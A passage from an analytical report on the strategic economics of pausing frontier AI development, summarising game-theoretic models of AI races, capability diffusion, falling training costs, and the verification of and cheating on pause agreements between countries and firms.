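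A finished model spreads most easily of all. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A developer that has trained such a model can't prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy.

### What a training run costs a year later

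*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), estimates how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. It places 179 models on one capability scale, then estimates how much capability extra compute adds, using three families of Meta's Llama models that differ in size within each family but share the same training methods. In these families, capability rises by about 0.168 points whenever compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among the best models of each period, better methods added about 0.297 points a year with compute held fixed. A year of better methods therefore raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

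This figure is very uncertain. The estimate is a factor of 4 based on Llama 2 alone and 20 based on Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range runs from 1 (no saving) to 50. Ho and colleagues also leave out distilled models, so an actor that trains on a stronger model's outputs might save more.

Other estimates mostly overlap with this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of two to six a year, based on a 2024 study, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a factor of three for methods and adds that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year.

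Take a training run that costs $100 million today. With a factor of three from methods and 1.3 from hardware, the price falls by a factor of 3.9, to about $26 million after a year. Other rates give:

| Yearly saving from better methods | Cost after 6 months | Cost after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $88 million | $77 million |
| Factor of 3 | $51 million | $26 million |
| Factor of 6 | $36 million | $13 million |
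| Factor of 50 | $12 million | $1.5 million |

These figures cover only the compute for the final training run. A new developer would also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

The number of actors this adds depends on how many have budgets between the old price and the new one. As an illustration, suppose the number of actors able to afford the run doubles whenever the price falls by a factor of four. If methods improve by a factor of three a year, two holders become four after about a year and eight after about two. If each holder poses an independent 5 percent risk, the total risk rises from 10 percent with two holders to 34 percent with eight. If methods improve by a factor of six a year, there are eight holders after about 16 months.

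An actor with $1 million to spend would have to wait more than three years at the slower rate and more than two at the faster one. Unless someone steals or releases a finished model, a one-year pause would mostly spread dangerous capabilities to well-funded companies and governments.

Prices might also fall more slowly during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured improvement in methods. It attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers (the design behind today's language models) and to a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more at larger scale. If this is right, small actors save less than the table suggests, and progress could slow if the largest training runs stopped growing.

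Barnett expects the savings to continue without further measures. He thinks governments that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as large training runs. Limits on research would be hard to enforce if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, and harder still if AI systems could do the research.

### When does less copying outweigh cheaper training?

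If the leader pauses, others have less to copy. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit of pacing American companies, even if China doesn't follow.

The earlier example, in which the leader gains 1 point a month, can show both effects. Suppose the leader has just reached a dangerous level and stops for 12 months, then continues at its old speed. One group of actors is 6 points behind and another is 18 points behind, and all of them would normally keep pace with the leader. Some actors make most of their progress by copying the leader, while others gain 1 point a month whatever the leader does, for example because training keeps getting cheaper.

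| Actor's starting position | Progress from copying | Reaches the dangerous level, no pause | Reaches it, 12-month pause | Leader's advantage at that moment, no pause | Leader's advantage, 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points behind | 80% | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 points | None |
| 6 points behind | None | Month 6 | Month 6 | 6 points | None |
| 18 points behind | 90% | Month 18 | Month 25 | 18 points | 13 points |
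| 18 points behind | None | Month 18 | Month 18 | 18 points | 6 points |

The pause never makes anyone reach the dangerous level sooner. It delays the actors that copy the leader and doesn't change when the others get there. But in every case, the leader has a smaller lead when the other actor reaches that level.

The pause is therefore harmless or helpful if the danger is only that criminals or reckless developers have the capability by a certain date, but it makes things worse if safety depends on the leader having much stronger AI to defend against everyone else. The leader loses the most protection against a rival near the frontier, which can catch up. Actors that start far behind still trail the leader, though those that can advance without copying it get much closer.

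Pausing before anyone reaches the dangerous level can also delay the capability itself. If the dangerous level is 6 points above where the leader stops, the leader reaches it at month 18 instead of month 6. If all the other actors rely on copying, the world gets an extra year without the capability, but it then spreads faster. The nearby copier gets it about 4.5 months after the leader instead of 6, and the distant copier about 15 months after instead of 18. If a nearby actor doesn't need to copy, it reaches the dangerous level at month 12, before the leader, so the pause delays the capability by only six months.

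These numbers are for a leader that restarts at its old speed. If its compute kept growing and it could restart faster, as in Gan's calibration, it would regain more of its advantage. But Gan's model has only one follower, so it can't show how many others would reach a dangerous level.

Barnett also favors acting early. Until someone trains a dangerous model, governments only need to monitor the groups of chips large enough to train one. Afterward, they would have to monitor every group that can run it, including much smaller ones.

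### Slowing the followers down

In Gan's model, a slower follower allows a longer pause. The table compares two ways of slowing its own research, such as restricting its supply of chips, with cutting diffusion, such as by protecting algorithms better, all under first-arrival closure:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Total risk after a 12-month pause | Total risk after the longest pause that keeps the lead |
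|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Its own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Halving diffusion lowers the total risk by 11 percentage points. About four of those points come from slowing the follower alone, and about seven come from the leader using the three months it gains to keep pausing.

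The table compares halving diffusion with slowing research by a quarter, a much smaller change, so security seems to do better than chip restrictions. In the constant-speed example with 80 percent diffusion, halving either the follower's own research speed or its rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 to about 16.5 months.

Gan also derives a rule for small changes. A 10 percent cut in the follower's own research adds roughly a tenth of the leader's lead to the catch-up time. A 10 percent cut in diffusion adds roughly a tenth of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead. For a catch-up time of 12 months, this gives:

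| Leader's lead | Added by cutting own research 10% | Added by cutting diffusion 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.4 months | 0.8 months |
| 6 months | 0.6 months | 0.6 months |
| 8 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |

Better security therefore works best against a follower that mostly copies, and chip restrictions work best against one that does most of its own research. The choice between them depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying, which is uncertain.

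Neither policy slows an actor that downloads a finished model. If the closest follower releases its model openly, actors far behind it no longer need to copy the leader or pay for a training run, so the spread of a capability depends heavily on the least cautious developer that has it.

Chip controls might still limit how many actors can train such models themselves. According to Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, and only a few factories make the most advanced AI chips. He thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without records. More chips reach more places every year, so tracking them will be harder for a government that starts later.

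### Time to build defenses

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI development might have to slow to give society "enough time" to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios. This reason for slowing down has little to do with who leads. Developers could use the time between the first dangerous model and its spread to fix the weaknesses that other actors would exploit.

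If defenses halve the risk from each holder, from 5 to 2.5 percent, eight holders carry a total risk of 18 percent, about the same as four holders without the defenses. If the number of holders doubles every year, defenses have to halve the risk per holder every year to keep the total steady. If they improve faster than that, waiting lowers the total risk even as the capability spreads.

Cybersecurity is the most promising case for defense. Axios reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A developer with such a model can help software makers fix flaws before other actors have a model that can find them. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a large developer could defend well even without a better model than attackers have, because it can run more copies and run them faster. A pause could free chips from capability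 research for this work.

In the 18-point example, the pause gives defenders seven more months before the copying actor gets the dangerous capability, but no extra time before the actor that doesn't copy gets it. It also leaves defenders with weaker AI when the actor gets the capability than they would have had without a pause. Neither Gan nor Pilz and colleagues estimate how fast defenses improve, so it is unclear whether extra months or stronger models would help defenders more.

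In biology, even a much better model might not be enough for defense. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. If attackers have this kind of advantage, a lead in AI offers little protection, and Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare early to restrict the spread of the capability.

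## Is it ever in a developer's own interest to pause alone?

A pause can lower the total risk and still be a bad choice for the country or company that makes it, which gives up some of its chance of winning while everyone shares the gain in safety. A self-interested player might therefore race even if it accepted every estimate of the danger. Its best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and a pause is hardest to justify when the rival will race regardless.

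### Two pictures of the race

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is always the best choice, while in a stag hunt it is best only against a rival that races. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between the US and China to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Here are one country's payoffs in their example and in Gan's game:

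| Game | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (Gan) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Trust dilemma (Katzke and Futerman) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

(Katzke and Futerman's own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, but only this order fits their description.)

"The Manhattan Trap" starts from a belief held by supporters of racing, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that saw itself losing might attack data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. The paper concludes that a country that believes superintelligence would bring this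 advantage should expect a race to be terrible for itself as well.

With the payoffs Katzke and Futerman use, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that the two countries could keep an agreement even with quite imperfect ways of checking on each other. But if the rival is certain to race, the country's payoff is 0 for holding back and 1 for racing.

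In another example, a country knowingly accepts a risk of extinction. The US thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. Building is then the smaller risk. If China were certain to build, building would be the smaller risk for the US even with a 90 percent chance of losing control.

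Some opponents of racing argue that the danger alone rules out a prisoner's dilemma, but a short calculation supports them only if the risk is high enough. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss −1, a catastrophe −k, and having no powerful AI 0. The first AI causes a catastrophe with probability p, and later ones don't affect the outcome. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − p) − kp, so it is better than holding back only if p is below 1/(1 + k). If a catastrophe is four times as bad as a win is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma below a 20 percent risk and a trust dilemma above it. If a catastrophe is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 5 percent.

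But if the rival builds, a country gets −kp on average by joining an even race and −(1 − p) − kp by staying out. The expected loss from catastrophe, kp, is the same either way, so joining is better at any risk below 100 percent. So the argument supports a mutual pause but not a lone one.

### When waiting beats joining

In Gan's game, joining a race can add to the danger. A country compares two payoffs when its rival is already racing:

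- Joining: (1 − p2)(Y + χZ) − c
- Waiting: (1 − p1)Y − d

Y is the value the country puts on surviving, apart from any question of who controls powerful AI. Z is the extra value of having that control, and χ is the share of control it expects to get if both countries race. Developing AI costs c, and pausing costs d. The probability of catastrophe is p1 if one country goes ahead and p2 if both do, and a catastrophe destroys everything the country values. Joining is better if

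(1 − p2)χZ > (c − d) + (p2 − p1)Y

The left side is the control the country could win by racing, multiplied by the country's chance of survival. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the expected loss from the added risk.

Gan sets Y = 1, Z = 4, χ = 0.5, c = 0.8, d = 0.2, p1 = 20 percent and p2 = 40 percent. The left side is then 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the country does better by racing. If only p2, the risk from a two-way race, changes, the two sides are equal at about 53 percent. Above that, the country does better by waiting, even though its rival will not stop.

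The country would still race if its rival paused, because that choice doesn't depend on p2. Each country then wants to race while the other pauses, a situation game theorists call a game of chicken.

Gan says that no evidence guides his choice of Y and Z. With his numbers, a country values control of AI four times as much as everything else about surviving. If the risks stay at 20 and 40 percent and Z stays at 4, the country's best choices change with Y as follows:

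| Value of surviving (Y) | Best reply to a racing rival | Best reply to a paused rival |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Race | Race |
| 3 to 8 | Wait | Race |
| Above 8 | Wait | Pause |

A government that valued its people's survival twice as much as control would pause alone at risk levels where the government in Gan's model races.

In Gan's main scenario, where the risk is 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after discovering that the follower had broken an agreement, so the follower could cheat without fear of a response. Gan finds that the threat to restart becomes believable after about six months of a mutual pause, when safety research has made a race more survivable.

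The comparison also depends on p1, the danger from a rival that goes ahead alone. Gan assumes that one racer is never more dangerous than two, which may be false if the careful country is the one that waits. In his calibration, the follower's systems alone would carry a risk of roughly 95 percent, compared with 80 percent in a race that the leader usually wins. With those figures, waiting is worth −0.15 and joining −0.20, and waiting is slightly better only because it saves 0.6 in development costs.

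### A catastrophe that cancels out

The finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two countries in his model are close to deploying AGI, and each decides whether to go first. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AI works as intended and is worth V, of which the second country gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each country D, whichever one deployed the AI. The payoffs are:

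- Going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both payoffs include the same loss, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a country compares them. If S is below one half, going first is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), which doesn't depend on D.

For example, suppose I is 1, π is 50 percent, S is 0 and D is 10. Without a rival, a country would deploy only if V were above 12, to make up for the expected loss. With a rival, it would deploy if V were above 2. If V is 6, going first is worth −3 and coming second is worth −5, so the country deploys even though it expects the AI to do it more harm than good. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region." If D rises from 10 to 100, the range grows from 2–12 to 2–102.

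Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The loss from war is then a reason only against striking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. He also expects a limited AI disaster to do little to slow a race. It might convince both countries that D is larger, but D has no effect on who deploys.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters. If π falls from 50 to 10 percent in the example, the threshold for deployment rises from 2 to 10, because a country is less likely to get the prize. The threshold also rises if the loser gets a larger share of the value. It doubles from 2 to 4 if the second country gets a quarter, and if the two share the value equally, there is no reason to rush.

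The cancellation also requires both countries' systems to be equally safe. If a country thinks its own AI has a 50 percent chance of working and its rival's has only a 40 percent chance, going first reduces its expected loss by 0.1 × 10 = 1. This offsets the whole cost of deployment, so the country deploys no matter how small the prize is. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium." A developer that fears catastrophe and trusts itself more than its rivals therefore has the strongest reason to hurry.

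The effect reverses if a country thinks its rival's AI is more likely to work than its own. If it puts the chances at 40 percent for its own AI and 50 percent for its rival's, Tan's formula gives a threshold of 5, compared with 2.5 if both had 40 percent. With D at 100, the threshold would be 27.5 instead of 5. A developer that knew it was less careful than its rival would therefore have a selfish reason to let the rival win, and a larger catastrophe would make that reason stronger.

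### Does joining the race add danger?

Gan and Tan disagree because they assume different things about how waiting affects the risk. In Tan's model, if one country waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous AI at the same moment. In Gan's game, waiting removes one racer and cuts the risk from 40 to 20 percent.

If p1 and p2 both equal p, Gan's condition for joining becomes (1 − p)χZ > c − d. The value of surviving drops out of the condition, just as D does in Tan's model. With Gan's other numbers, waiting would then be the better choice only at a risk above 70 percent, and only because it saves money.

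The simple calculation with payoffs of 1, −1 and −k gives the same result. If only the first AI can cause a catastrophe, joining is always the better reply to a racing rival. If the second AI is just as dangerous, joining raises the risk from p to 1 − (1 − p)², and staying out is better whenever p is above 1/k. That threshold is 25 percent if a catastrophe is four times as bad as a win is good, and about 5 percent if it is 19 times as bad. The closure rule therefore affects incentives as well as total risk, since independent closure can give a country a selfish reason not to add a second dangerous system.

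Joining could also add danger if a rival cuts its own safety work under pressure, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, or learns from the leader's research and reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. Tan's model leaves out both effects because it covers only the final decision to deploy. His assumption is most plausible in the last weeks of a race, when a country can no longer do much about the safety of its rival's system. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND study of the choice countries face before a race begins. In that study, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage.

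A country deciding whether to pause years before anyone can build AGI is closer to Gan's situation. To justify pausing, it still has to believe that the race would be safer without it, and a careful leader with a careless follower may reasonably believe the opposite.

### How bad would a catastrophe have to be?

Roussel and colleagues calculate how much a state would have to fear catastrophe before a pause served its own interest. Besides the capability gap and the cost of a catastrophe, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1, their model has two main variables:

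- **W** is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- **σ** is uncertainty about the technology. When it is high, a capability gap says less about who will win.

Losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent if the winner races, based on surveys of AI researchers. In some of those surveys, 38 to 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Pausing removes a state's own risk but sets it back 0.15 on the capability scale.

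Let r be the probability that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, their formulas simplify as follows:

- If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause when C > 5.2r − 1.
- If the rival races, a state prefers to pause when C > 19.7r − 1.

If both states race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. The table shows what each state could achieve by pausing alone:

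| State's position | Chance of winning if both race | Chance of winning if it pauses alone | Risk of catastrophe if it pauses alone | Pauses alone if C is above | Pauses with a paused rival if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ahead | 88% | 62% | 5.7% | 1.4 | 0 |
| Level | 50% | 18% | 12.3% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 behind | 12% | 3% | 14.6% | 16.4 | 3.6 |

A state that is well ahead lowers its chance of winning by 26 percentage points if it pauses alone, and removes more than half of the risk of catastrophe. A state that is level with its rival gives up more of its chance of winning and removes less of the risk, because the rival will probably win and create most of the same risk. The level state would have to consider a catastrophe almost nine times as bad as a win is good before pausing alone made sense.

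With a lead of 0.2 and C between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses, the follower races, and neither gains by changing its choice. Roussel and colleagues call this unilateral-pause equilibrium "Subversion." If C is below 1.4, both states race, and if it is above 3.6, both pause. When neither rival has a lead, a lone pause is never an equilibrium. If C is then between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where both pause or both race depending on what each expects the other to do.

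Greater uncertainty makes pausing easier. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold for a lone pause between level rivals falls from 8.9 to 2.2, because racing gives less of an advantage when luck matters more. If σ stays at 0.1 and W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold falls to 5.9.

These thresholds probably make a lone pause look too attractive. A paused state in this model can still win the race with a perfectly safe AI, so its "pause" resembles slower, more careful development. A leader that really stopped would lose more of its lead each month, as Gan's leader does. In this model, pausing also removes all of the state's own risk for a fixed penalty, no matter how little its researchers learn.

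A government's choice depends on how bad it believes a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is shifting, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But their evidence is more about the views of experts and the public than those of the officials who would decide.

### Could the follower gain by stopping?

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower has the least to gain from pausing alone. Some people nevertheless argue that a follower with no chance of winning should be the first to stop, because its racing only puts pressure on the leader. If it stopped and proved that it had, the leader would have time to be careful, and the winning AI would be safer.

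In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a follower can gain by pausing alone. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader can set a safety level of only 0.4, and the follower, which loses, gets 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the follower stops until the gap is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.8. The risk of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent, and the follower's payoff doubles to 0.4 even though it still loses. At an enmity of 1, the follower gets nothing whether or not it stops, so it has no reason to.

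For the follower, the argument depends on four conditions:

- It has almost no chance of winning, even at full speed.
- It would rather see the leader win safely than have a catastrophe.
- A second-best AI would be worth little to it.
- The leader would use the extra time for safety.

The leader must also be able to tell whether the follower has stopped. If the follower starts again, the leader must find out soon enough to restart and still win. The leader must also be willing to give up some months of progress for a lower risk.

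The first condition can fail as soon as the plan succeeds, because the follower's position is no longer hopeless once the leader slows down. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower that is 0.2 behind has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states race, but a 38 percent chance if it races against a paused leader. The follower may therefore be tempted to start again, and staying paused is in its own interest only if C is above 3.6.

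If the leader doesn't respond at all, the follower's pause gives up its chance of winning but lowers the total risk only from 15 to 14.6 percent, because most of the danger came from the leader.

Few followers are likely to be sure they have lost, since a new method or a stolen model could let them catch up. Second place may also be worth having, particularly if AI improves gradually and defense is easier than attack. If there are several followers, all those close to the leader would have to stop, because the leader's safety depends on how close its nearest remaining rival is.

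A leader could try to make its follower give up by racing further ahead, but this would increase the danger in the meantime. It would also require the follower to trust the leader with even more power. Promising to treat the losers well might do more to persuade the follower, if the leader could make that promise believable.

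## Can one side's restraint lead its rivals to slow down?

Pausing alone is rarely worthwhile if the rival will race no matter what. But a rival that sees the leader slow down might decide it no longer needs to hurry. Most of the models so far can't show this, because each side chooses its speed or safety level only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other's choices.

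### When slowing down together is an equilibrium

In this model, full speed is 1 and safety advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster begins once the more capable firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, and it rises with the gap. A firm's profit grows at rate α if the firm advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β if its rival does. Because α is larger than β, both profits grow when the firms advance together. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier for firms that cared about a disaster's harm to society as well as their own lost profits.

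The paper compares two patterns of behavior. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader chooses a point at which to slow or stop so that it can. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety to catch up if they are ahead of it, then both advance at speed g, which keeps the hazard at zero.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with safety. If they pace, their profits grow at a rate of g(α − β). If they race, profits grow faster, by (1 − g)(α − β), but the firms face a hazard that rises the longer they race. Fudenberg and Koh convert this rising danger into an "effective hazard," the constant hazard that would make the race worth the same to the firms. Both firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if

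effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Now suppose the follower will race forever. A leader that slows from full speed to g gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. The follower's progress hurts it equally either way, so β drops out. A short slowdown still pays for itself if

effective hazard > (1 − g)α

These two cutoffs divide the possible races into three regions:

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
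|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | No | Yes |

The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so the middle region is wide when one firm's progress greatly reduces the other's profits. In that region, each firm would slow down if it expected the other to, and race otherwise.

Faster safety research, more dangerous AI, and more patient firms each make pacing easier to sustain. But safety research can't rule out a race by itself. If the hazard rises in proportion to how far AI capabilities exceed the safe level, racing is still an equilibrium when the danger is low enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as firms can advance capabilities.

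Pacing also has to start before capabilities get far ahead of safety. After that, even firms that would otherwise pace keep racing, because safety would take a long time to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

### What the leader risks by going first

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader's capability is 0.20, exactly level with safety, and the follower's is 0.10. These are the leader's total discounted profits, measured against its profit rate at the start:

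| What the leader does | What the follower does | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slows to safety's pace, then races once the follower is level | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slows to safety's pace and stays there | Races until it is level, then slows too | 0.3699 |

(The last figure is not in their paper but follows from their formulas.)

A leader that expects its rival to race forever doesn't slow down. But if the rival would slow down after catching up, the leader can bring about lasting restraint by slowing down first. Doing so lowers the leader's payoff by about 1.5 percent if the rival keeps racing and raises it by about 7 percent if the rival slows too, so it is worth trying if the leader sees more than about a 17 percent chance that the rival will join in. By the same formulas, the follower's payoff rises by 36 percent when both slow down, because it closes the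 gap and also escapes the danger.

The leader risks so little because it has only a small lead to lose. If the gap were more than about 0.29 instead of 0.10, the leader would rather race than slow down at once, even if it knew that the follower would slow down too. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large lead lets the leader be cautious. In this model, a lead is profitable in itself, so a firm with a large lead has more to lose by letting its rival catch up.

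The numbers in the example illustrate the middle region and do not describe real firms, but the pattern is still relevant to a pause. Whichever equilibrium the firms are in, the follower races at full speed until it catches up, so the leader's restraint brings no visible response at first. A government or company that slowed down first but gave up after a few months because its rival was still racing could be abandoning a plan that was working.

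Firms can also use threats. Suppose both firms pace, keeping to an agreed speed, until one of them departs from it, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard can never exceed the upper cutoff, this threat sustains pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. With a higher hazard, a firm might not want to carry out the threat, because racing would hurt it too.

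A rival's self-interest also gives some protection to a firm that pauses. Once the firm has stopped, the rival alone decides how far capabilities move ahead of safety, and a disaster would wipe out all the rival's profits. By applying this argument repeatedly, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date in every equilibrium. The bound requires that firms discount the future heavily and that safety advances at more than half of full speed.

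### Why a promise to go slower can slow a rival

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that rivals respond by moving faster, because the firms in their model adjust how carefully they work as well as how fast. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. Each firm puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms, so splitting the same total resources among more firms brings AGI sooner and makes it more dangerous.

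A much cruder example than theirs shows how this works. Say that each firm puts a share x of its resources into speed. Its chance of finishing first is its share of everyone's total speed, and its AI then causes a catastrophe with probability x. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. If no firm can gain by changing its own share, the results are:

| Number of firms | Share put into speed | Risk of catastrophe | Each firm's expected payoff |
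|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −0.09 |

With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out would still face a 25 percent risk of catastrophe from the other three, giving it a payoff of −0.25, so it stays in. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which all of them race even though the prize has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins," since a catastrophe would affect them anyway (UChicago Harris, 2026).

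If one of the two firms in the first row commits to putting only 10 percent into speed and its rival stays at 20 percent, the committed firm's payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.13. But the rival does better by slowing to about 15 percent. It is now the favorite, so more speed adds less to its chance of winning and puts at risk a prize it will probably get. When the rival slows, the risk of catastrophe falls from 20 to 13 percent. Both firms end up better off than before the commitment, with payoffs of 0.22 for the committed firm and 0.38 for its rival.

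Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that a credible commitment has to be hard to drop, because the firm that made it will want to drop it. In the example, once the rival has slowed to 15 percent, the committed firm could raise its payoff from 0.22 to 0.27 by quietly going back to 18 percent. The rival would expect this and so wouldn't slow down. Several leading AI companies have already weakened their earlier promises to pause, so a new promise without outside enforcement may not persuade anyone.

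UChicago Harris suggests that this also explains why some AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to cut corners. According to the paper, a public AGI project that put safety first could also make private firms more cautious. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer if there are few firms and more dangerous if there are many. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous if only two or three firms are developing it, although it might make AGI safer if many are.

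### Why some rivals would speed up instead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. Supporters of racing fear that a rival will see a pause as its chance to win. Both can be right, because the response depends on the rival's position in the race.

A rival close behind is probably already going about as fast as it can. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a rival can't speed up when the leader slows, so it either keeps its pace or slows down later. In the example with two equal firms, each hurries partly because the other does, and either can slow down if the other does.

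A rival far behind may have been cautious because it saw little chance of winning. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader's pause improves that chance considerably, so a long pause could bring such a rival back into the race. A short pause that leaves a clear gap is less likely to do this, but also less likely to lead to the joint restraint that starts once the two sides are level.

There may also be many more than two competitors, so a leader that slows down with one rival could still lose to another that keeps racing. Fudenberg and Koh's model doesn't cover this case because it has only two firms.

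### Progress that rivals can't see

A firm can respond only to what it can observe, and developers often keep their strongest models private for a while. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and releasing it. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't erase that lead.

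In the region with low risk, the lag makes no difference because the firms won't pace anyway. With an effective hazard above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, since even an undetected race is too dangerous to be worthwhile. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. The table uses the values of α, β and g from before, the same discount rate, and a constant hazard whenever capabilities are above safety:

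| Hazard above safety | Longest lag at which firms still pace | Lead a cheater could build in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the lower cutoff) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1 or more (the upper cutoff) | Any | – |

If the unit of time is a year, firms can tolerate a lag of about a month at a hazard of 0.6 and about seven months at 0.9. I wouldn't take the months literally, because firms in this example discount the future much faster than real ones do. The comparison is more useful because it shows that the less dangerous firms think a race would be, the more they need to know about each other's unreleased models.

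Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with embedded evaluators, such as staff of the testing organization METR who follow a company's internal research. This would help only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw. If an evaluator reports privately to the company or publishes months later, rivals remain about as uncertain as before. Companies may also resist such openness to protect their trade secrets.

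### How cheating turns a mutual pause into a lone one

Hidden progress is most dangerous during an agreed pause. If the follower secretly resumes research, the leader is pausing alone without knowing it, and has only the time the follower needs to catch up in which to find out and restart. Gan calls this the response window. In his calibration it is 12 months at the start of the pause, but growing compute shortens it to 8.6 months after a year. If the follower resumed research at that point and the leader took 10 months to find out, it would be too late.

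Gan asks how much inspection would deter the follower from cheating, using the same payoffs as before: 2.5 each if both countries comply, 3.2 for a successful cheater, and 1.0 each if the other country finds out in time and restarts the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery reaches about 32 percent, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then about 2.5, the same as for complying.

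The inspectors uncover cheating at random times. If they would take 31 months on average, they have a 32 percent chance of uncovering it within 12 months, which is enough at the start. Later they have less time, so they must work faster, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race and won't pay more than that for monitoring. At Gan's prices, that pays for inspectors who would uncover cheating in 18 months on average. They would need 6.9 months to have a 32 percent chance, so the agreement needs a response window at least that long.

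| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Average time to a discovery that deters cheating | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
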